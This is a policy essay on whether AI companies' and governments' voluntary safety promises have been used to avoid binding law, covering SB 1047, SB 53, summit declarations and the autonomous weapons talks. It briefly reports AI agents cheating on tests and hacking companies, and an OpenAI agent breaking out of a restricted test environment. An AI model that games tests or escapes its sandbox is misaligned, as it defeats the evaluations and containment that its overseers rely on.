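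The promises still helped OpenAI's case. Legislators who rejected the bill in favour of federal action would want to know what federal action there was, and Congress had passed no law requiring companies to test their models or follow a safety plan. OpenAI listed its own promises under a heading about existing federal efforts, together with the executive order and three bills still before Congress. This made the federal effort look more substantial than it was.

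OpenAI also wrote that it had "signed on to" the executive order, which it said included the voluntary commitments. The companies had made those commitments three months before the order, and companies do not sign executive orders. This may have been a slip, since OpenAI gave the right sequence earlier in the letter. But it blurred the distinction Wiener's bill was meant to address, between a company's promise and a government's instruction.

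When it opposed SB 1047, OpenAI cited the Seoul Declaration, which governments signed. It did not cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed itself at the same summit three months earlier and which resembled the bill more closely than its other promises did. If OpenAI had been arguing that its promises made the bill redundant, it would probably have cited those commitments first. The omission is therefore evidence against the third premise, although it also meant OpenAI did not have to explain why it opposed a law so similar to its own promise.

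OpenAI also did not mention that the companies had intended the White House commitments to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. It could answer that "regulations" in a White House document must refer to federal ones, but the text does not specify this. OpenAI told Wiener that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". Critics can use that remark to support the first premise, since it suggests that the commitments required little that OpenAI was not already doing.

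The letter therefore only partly supports the third premise. OpenAI used the promises as evidence that federal work was under way, not as a sufficient replacement for law. In its 2022 white paper for EU officials, OpenAI came closer to claiming that its own conduct was enough, but it had not yet signed any of these promises.

No federal law followed, and more than two years later *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation in the United States had "largely stalled". OpenAI could not have been sure of this in August 2024, but Anthropic, writing to Newsom on the same day, already doubted that Congress would act in time.

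### How deemed compliance works

OpenAI's second letter relied much more on voluntary arrangements. On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Governor Newsom. He asked California to treat developers as "compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name the bill or ask Newsom to veto it.

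This arrangement is called deemed compliance, and it works as follows:

1. A state passes a law with several duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.
2. Legislators include a clause that names other schemes the state will accept instead.
3. A developer joins one of those schemes.
4. The state treats the developer as having met its requirements, even if the developer has not done everything on the state's list. The attorney general then has no breach to sue over.

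Such clauses can be sensible because they spare companies from reporting the same facts twice, and the public loses little if the other scheme is at least as strict and somebody enforces it. Much depends on whether the developer must keep obeying the other scheme or only join it. Lehane proposed treating a developer as compliant if it were to "sign onto" a framework or "enter into" an agreement. Read literally, his proposal would let a developer sign, neglect the required tests and remain compliant in California.

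The two schemes Lehane offered also differ in legal force. The EU's code of practice is a way to comply with the AI Act, so a signatory that ignores the code may still have to answer to the European Commission for breaking the Act. Lehane had good reason to say that the code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. But California would have relied on a foreign regulator and had no say over how strictly it enforced the rules. Californians might also have learned less, because the code's signatories send their safety frameworks to regulators, while SB 53 requires companies to publish them.

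No comparable law backs the federal testing agreements. OpenAI had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, to evaluate its models for abilities that matter to national security. A company could refuse such an agreement or accept only a narrow one. Lehane did not say what an agreement would have to contain, beyond being "safety-oriented". If California had accepted this proposal, a company could have met a legal duty by making a voluntary agreement that covered only part of that duty.

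This request is the clearest support in either letter for the third premise, because it would make no sense without the voluntary agreement. But it is a milder case than the usual accusation describes, because Lehane wanted an alternative way to comply with a state law, and one of his two alternatives was backed by a binding law.

Lehane also argued, reasonably, that federal agencies can run tests that require secret information and national security expertise, which "a state simply cannot do". That is a good reason for California to accept federal results on whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but a weaker reason to excuse a company from publishing its safety framework or reporting an accident, since the state needs no secret information for either. His other arguments were about competition. He warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while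 Chinese companies ignored them.

In the same letter, he asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily. If the state had granted both requests in full, its rules would have directly bound only large developers that had neither signed the code nor made a federal agreement. Meta had refused to sign the code, but it could have qualified by making an agreement with a federal agency.

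SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, contains a much narrower clause that applies only to reporting safety incidents. State officials may accept a federal standard in place of California's if it is substantially equivalent or stricter, which spares developers from filing duplicate reports. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated California law.

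### Promises that legislators asked for

Promises can also accompany demands for law. In September 2026, legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, called on the leading laboratories to agree on how to slow their work. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The legislators wanted the laboratories to negotiate the agreement jointly and to let third parties verify it.

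The sponsors said they did not see this "as a replacement for robust actions" by states, the federal government or international bodies. They were asking the companies to move first because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They needed the disclaimer because they had also called coordinated efforts to pace AI "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe, and a lobbyist could quote that phrase against the next bill.

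OpenAI took a similar position later that month. Sam Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation to start work (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI was already writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable. He also did not think OpenAI had to wait for the antitrust exemption that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had requested so that competitors could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. In 2024 OpenAI had cited federal efforts as a reason for California to hold off on legislating, but now it was offering to act before Congress did.

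Promises made this way can still become a reason not to legislate if someone else cites them as one. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

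The third premise is about what the signer argued, so Sacks's remark does not count against Anthropic. But the remark does show why a signer that wants legislation should say so when it signs. Otherwise, officials who oppose legislation can present the promise as the industry's preferred solution.

### The proposals of November 2026

OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They wanted all the leading laboratories to agree on these limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They said shared rules were necessary so that cautious laboratories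 would not fall behind. They also said caution had already come at a "real competitive cost" to OpenAI that September, when an agent broke out of a restricted test environment and the company paused work on its strongest models.

A shared limit would improve on the Seoul promise, which lets each company choose its own threshold. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to any that did not. The Seoul text also lacked an inspector and a penalty, and the state sponsors had asked for outside verification.

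These gaps do not make the proposal an argument against law. Altman and Brockman addressed it to other laboratories and did not direct it against a particular bill. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for national and international standards, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI's position will be easier to judge if Congress considers a bill with capability limits. The company could support writing the limits into law and giving someone the power to enforce them, or it could cite the laboratories' agreement as a reason to leave them out.

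Anthropic responded on 4 December, mainly about how to measure capability. OpenAI favoured perplexity, a score based on how well a model predicts text, which is closely related to pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit based on it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning instead. These objections apply equally whether the limit is set by a promise or a statute.

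Amodei dealt with legislation more directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators working inside companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
- controls on the overall pace of frontier development.

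He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as "first steps" towards following this framework, which the company hoped "to formalize over time". For example, Anthropic had already committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and he now wanted legislation to include the same measure. The promise thus served to show that the proposed duty was practical.

Amodei's position on state law was also very different from the one Lehane took in 2025. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability for harm.

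Anthropic's own lobbying complicates this record. Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as a bill. Cimino also said, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz was not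 persuaded and thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a text as a starting point for negotiation.

The draft does not support the third premise, because Anthropic was proposing a law rather than citing a promise as a reason not to pass one. But if Hashim is right about the draft's likely effect, a weak law could prevent strict rules more effectively than any promise, since legislators who had passed it could tell voters they had already regulated AI.

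## Governments that signed safety declarations and then drew back

Critics also accuse governments of safety-washing, that is, of taking credit for their concern about dangerous AI while working to prevent binding rules on the same dangers. This differs from the charge against companies because a government that fights a safety law is usually refusing to impose a duty on somebody else, while a company is trying to avoid a duty of its own. No government promised at Bletchley or Seoul to pass a law.

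Four kinds of conduct can give that impression:

- signing a declaration while opposing binding rules on the risks it describes;
- dropping the policy of a previous government that signed;
- refusing to sign a later declaration because it is weaker or deals with something else;
- failing to pass a promised law for lack of time or votes.

The charge of safety-washing fits only governments that sign safety declarations while opposing binding rules. A president who openly campaigned against a predecessor's AI policy is not a hypocrite for ending it, although a country's promises are less reliable if they change with every election. A government that refuses to sign a weak declaration may want a stronger one. Lack of time is a good excuse for delaying legislation for a year or so, but a poor one for a government with a large majority that has passed plenty of other bills. A country can do several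 of these things in turn, as Britain has.

### The three-country paper of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Less than three weeks later, Reuters reported that they had agreed on a joint paper about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The EU was then in final negotiations over the AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that build these models. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

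Under this plan, each developer would publish a model card, a document describing how its model works, what it can do and where it fails. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could create a sanctions system if developers were later found to be breaking the code. Companies had already promised very similar reports at the White House that July.

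The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it rather than in the technology itself. That is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley Declaration they had just signed, which accepted that catastrophic harm could stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and expressly included foundation models among these. If the danger comes from what a model can do, a law that covers only its applications leaves out the model's developer, the company best placed to reduce that danger.

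Their motive seems to have been industrial. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies trying to compete with much larger American ones. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron complained publicly that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. That is a reason to oppose strict rules, but it has little to do with whether flexible rules make AI safer.

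For a few weeks, the three-country paper was a clear example of governments signing a safety declaration while opposing binding rules on the same risks. But in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, and in February 2024 all the member states, including these three, approved the Act.

### What weakened between Bletchley and New Delhi

Two more summits followed Bletchley and Seoul, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The table compares the safety content of the four summits' texts. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which was more specific than the leaders' declaration.

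| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers described | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Risks to the integrity of information | None in particular |
| What governments planned to do about safety | Study the risks together and develop their own policies | Propose thresholds for severe risk | Continue work on transparency; "note" the earlier voluntary commitments | Share voluntary tools and guidance |
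| Countries that signed | 28 at the summit | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), covers much besides safety. Its signatories wanted to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries, avoid market concentration, and make AI sustainable for people and the planet. They discussed energy use for the first time at a summit in this series and supported research on how AI affects jobs. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They did not mention weapons, catastrophic harm or loss of control. Like the earlier texts, the statement applies only to civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive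 and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

The most important omission from the Paris statement is thresholds for severe risk. It contains none and does not mention the plan ministers made at Seoul to propose some in time for the summit. They had described the plan only as an ambition, so leaving it out was hardly a breach. But proposing thresholds was the most definite task governments had set themselves, and it would have given legislators a common standard to write into law.

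The signatories never intended the Paris statement to bind anyone. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every member state's delegation voted to endorse the statement, and lists it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains even less on safety. One of its seven themes, "Secure and Trusted AI", gets two short paragraphs. In them, the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may adapt. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk".

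In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the four texts lost precision but not obligation, since none had legal force. Critics could hold a government that signed at Bletchley or Seoul to its description of particular dangers. But a government that signed at New Delhi could take almost any approach to frontier AI, or do nothing about it, without contradicting the text.

The summit declarations changed partly because the group of signatories grew. Most of the 90 countries at New Delhi have no company building frontier models, and many care more about getting affordable access to AI than about controlling the laboratories. Governments also continued some of the safety work elsewhere. Bletchley's plan for a shared scientific understanding resulted in the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025. A subject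 dropped from a summit declaration can therefore remain part of government policy, and each government's own conduct is better evidence of its position than the declaration.

### The United States

The Biden administration signed the safety declarations at Bletchley and Seoul and also made a binding rule. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

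The charge of safety-washing does not fit Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, and Trump's administration had neither signed the earlier declarations nor claimed credit for them. Critics can still say that the repeal made the public less safe.

Three weeks later the United States declined to sign the Paris statement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has since said that Vice President J.D. Vance's speech there was meant to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Britain also refused to sign, but complained that the statement had too little on security. Because the two governments had nearly opposite reasons, a refusal to sign is weak evidence of what a government wants.

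The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called this noteworthy given the administration's refusal at Paris. Yet on 20 February 2026, at the same New Delhi summit, Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he spoke before the leaders' statement came out.

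The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The New Delhi signatories created no international authority, agreed on no common rule, and expressly undertook to respect national sovereignty. Kratsios also did not reject all regulation. In the official text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were needed to earn the public's trust. He supported sector-specific rules and a national framework, written with legislators, that would prevent censorship and protect children, intellectual property and workers.

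Catastrophic risk was not on that list. Kratsios argued that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. An administration that says this publicly is not using the declaration to look concerned about safety. The White House even advertised its rejection of global governance as part of its message in its own summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios's advice against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts is harder to reconcile with the US signature, because the phrase describes the New Delhi declaration so well.

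By June 2026 the administration was taking a more active interest in frontier models. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

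This is close to the reverse of safety-washing, since the administration claimed to leave companies free and then compelled one of them to withdraw its products. But Anthropic and its competitors had no statutory standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. SB 1047 would have given them one, "unreasonable risk", though it was vague. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the voluntary framework. A company asked to cooperate has to consider what the government might do if it declines, so the framework is voluntary only in a limited sense.

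### Britain's missing bill

Britain's case is harder to judge because the Labour Party promised a law. A Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, was persistently rumoured to be preparing a bill to make developers' voluntary safety assessments compulsory. It lost office in July 2024 to Labour, whose manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

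The commitment soon softened. In the speech setting out the new government's programme, the King said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers, as UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024) reported. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their plans to align with the Trump administration. Labour had won one of the largest majorities in modern British history, so it was choosing to wait for Washington, not held back by a lack of votes or parliamentary time.

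That same month Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. A spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. The government denied that it was following the American lead. Its criticism was fair, since the statement does not mention national security and its signatories mostly welcomed governance discussions taking place elsewhere. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on governance and only general remarks about security. Either the government had lowered its standards, or it had other reasons for not signing in Paris.

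The previous British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. A few days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The change narrowed the institute's work. It continued to test frontier models but gained no legal power to demand access to them.

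IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that the next programme of bills, in May 2026, again had no AI bill. The law firm DLA Piper found in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) that ministers had put their AI measures into bills on other subjects, such as one letting businesses test new products in controlled conditions. Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The change of leader is a weak excuse for dropping the promise, since Burnham leads the same party and inherited the same manifesto.

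In the autumn, ministers gave several different accounts of their plans. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. A government spokesperson quoted in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) said "we should not assume" that existing law would always be enough.

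According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, took a different line at Labour's party conference. He said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there, so he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. Parliament has never voted on superintelligence, and copyright owners can remove the obstacle by selling a licence. Of all the British statements, this comes closest to safety-washing, because the minister claimed credit for a ban that does not exist and used it as a reason not to legislate.

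About two weeks later, Narayan sounded more willing. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The companies had already promised that at Seoul, and his statement did not make it a legal requirement.

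The government did seek some binding powers, through a bill on another subject. In October it added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and their suppliers. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the clause, that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers late, with little time for debate. The House of Commons considered amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the House of Lords was due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*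 (2026).

No dedicated AI bill was before Parliament at that point, and the government had set no timetable for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further. He accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, the year Britain will chair the group. It would cover human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI.

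On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further than Burnham, who had put legislation off until after an international agreement. Reynolds rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

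His worry about access has some basis. Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and it is a smaller market than the EU. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith takes this as a warning about regulation, but Britain had no AI law when its releases were delayed or withheld. The EU's rate was only four percentage points higher, although it has the strictest AI law in force in the West. The figures don't separate the effect of AI law from that of privacy or competition rules, so they aren't strong evidence for either side.

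Officials also fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models, Constantin reported, citing the Guardian. The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee saw the same dependence as a reason to legislate. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models, require incident reports and stop a release. Both sides therefore agree that companies can withdraw their cooperation. If ministers avoid legislating because they fear such a withdrawal, the voluntary arrangement is helping to keep binding law away, whether or not anyone intended that.

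Britain first failed to pass a law it had promised, and by December 2026 a senior minister was opposing one of that law's likely provisions. His stated motive was to keep access to useful technology, not a belief that flexible rules are safer or a wish to escape a duty. The Manchester Compact will give better evidence of the government's intentions. If ministers base a bill on an agreement in 2027, Burnham will have been sincere about the order of events. If they present the agreement as a substitute for a bill, critics will have good reason to say that Britain took credit for leadership on safety while avoiding the promised law.

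### China

China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not at Seoul. A country can sign without being closely involved. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said Chinese participation at New Delhi was "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

China had binding AI rules at home before Bletchley. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Regulators enforce these duties, so China cannot be accused of signing declarations to keep AI unregulated.

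China's 2023 rules mainly concern what a model produces. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens the state. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, though some of the dangers discussed at Bletchley and Seoul could first appear in such models. To address the severe risks of frontier models, China, much like Britain, has relied largely on voluntary frameworks and company promises, including DeepSeek's.

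## Political declarations offered in place of treaties

Nobody at Bletchley or Seoul proposed a treaty as an alternative to the declarations. With autonomous weapons, governments have had to choose between a political declaration and a treaty since 2023. That makes it easier to see which governments accept a rule's content but refuse to be bound by it. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones capable of this have already struck in some conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale.

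### Two routes for military AI

The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* reported that the department called it "a series of non-legally binding guidelines". Governments that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and must operate within a responsible human chain of command. They should also reduce unintended bias and accidents, and take "appropriate measures" from a system's development through its use. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a human must have over an attack.

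By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). Its supporters describe it as ten concrete measures, which they help each other carry out through expert meetings and training (UN Web TV, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*).

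The Hague summit was the first in the REAIM series, which has produced nonbinding texts of its own. China joined the call to action at The Hague but not the "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's text, and the United States and China did not.

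Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have worked mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed the issue since 2014. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a new protocol that would require meaningful human control and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

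The campaigners' estimates of support depend on the question. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that only 76 had said by September 2026 that they were ready to start negotiating one. The lower figure is the better guide, since supporting a treaty in principle commits a government to little. Even so, 70 of the 76 were parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that only about a dozen countries opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

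### The votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not legally binding, so a vote in favour does not commit a government to a treaty. The figures below come from two 2024 Human Rights Watch press releases, both titled *Killer Robots*, and from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

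| Date | For | Against | Abstained | US vote | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Collect governments' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Hold talks in a new UN forum |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States switched to voting against in 2025, possibly because President Trump had taken office that January or because the resolution had come closer to asking for a treaty.

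Another vote on the same day makes the second explanation less convincing. The United States was one of five countries to oppose a resolution on military AI in general that proposed informal exchanges in Geneva. A government that merely preferred nonbinding norms to a treaty would have had little reason to oppose discussing them, although it might have disliked doing so at the UN.

The Assembly also demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although in 2022 they had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the promise nor the resolution was binding. They may have objected to the resolution's wording, which covered whole command and communications systems and referred to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Still, the vote suggests that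 governments can be reluctant to have others demand what they have already promised.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

In September 2026 a CCW expert group finished three years of work on the possible contents of an agreement. The chair reminded delegates that their mandate was to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026), so the group did not have to decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group agreed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and included restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

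Human Rights Watch reported that several states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on weakening the text. The final version omits references to:

- the design and development of weapons;
- international law other than humanitarian law;
- ethical considerations;
- whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Two of these deletions are hard to reconcile with the Political Declaration, which calls for responsible development as well as use and says in its opening lines that military use of AI "can and should be ethical". Human Rights Watch does not say which government asked for which deletion. If the United States asked for these two, it removed from a possible treaty what it had encouraged dozens of other countries to promise. This would be close to the conduct that critics of safety-washing describe, though one administration wrote the declaration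 and another negotiated in Geneva.

On 22 October, 50 states asked for a firm mandate to negotiate, proposing three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Britain did not join the call. France, Germany and Italy did, although in 2023 they had wanted foundation model companies to regulate themselves.

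When the CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to defeat the proposal. The members instead gave the expert group until 2028 to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

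The wording of the new mandate is weaker than the seven countries wanted. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, not to "negotiate" one, and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. Russia had also blocked the conference from formally opening in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week.

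Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The rule is a fair defence of the chair, but it does not excuse the governments that withheld their consent.

### Would a treaty do better than a declaration?

Campaigners accuse the opponents of stalling while the weapons spread. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that the November decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Van Rooijen had already accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

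The accusation of delay fits both countries, but the charge of safety-washing fits only the United States, which wrote the Political Declaration and still prefers voluntary norms. Russia did not endorse the declaration and has opposed binding rules openly. However, it is hard to show that American opposition led to less binding law in 2026, because Russia could have blocked the mandate by itself.

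The main argument for a declaration is that it reaches governments that would never ratify a treaty. A protocol that the United States refused to join would not bind American forces, but in the declaration it has at least said publicly how it will use military AI, and journalists, allies and members of Congress can hold it to that.

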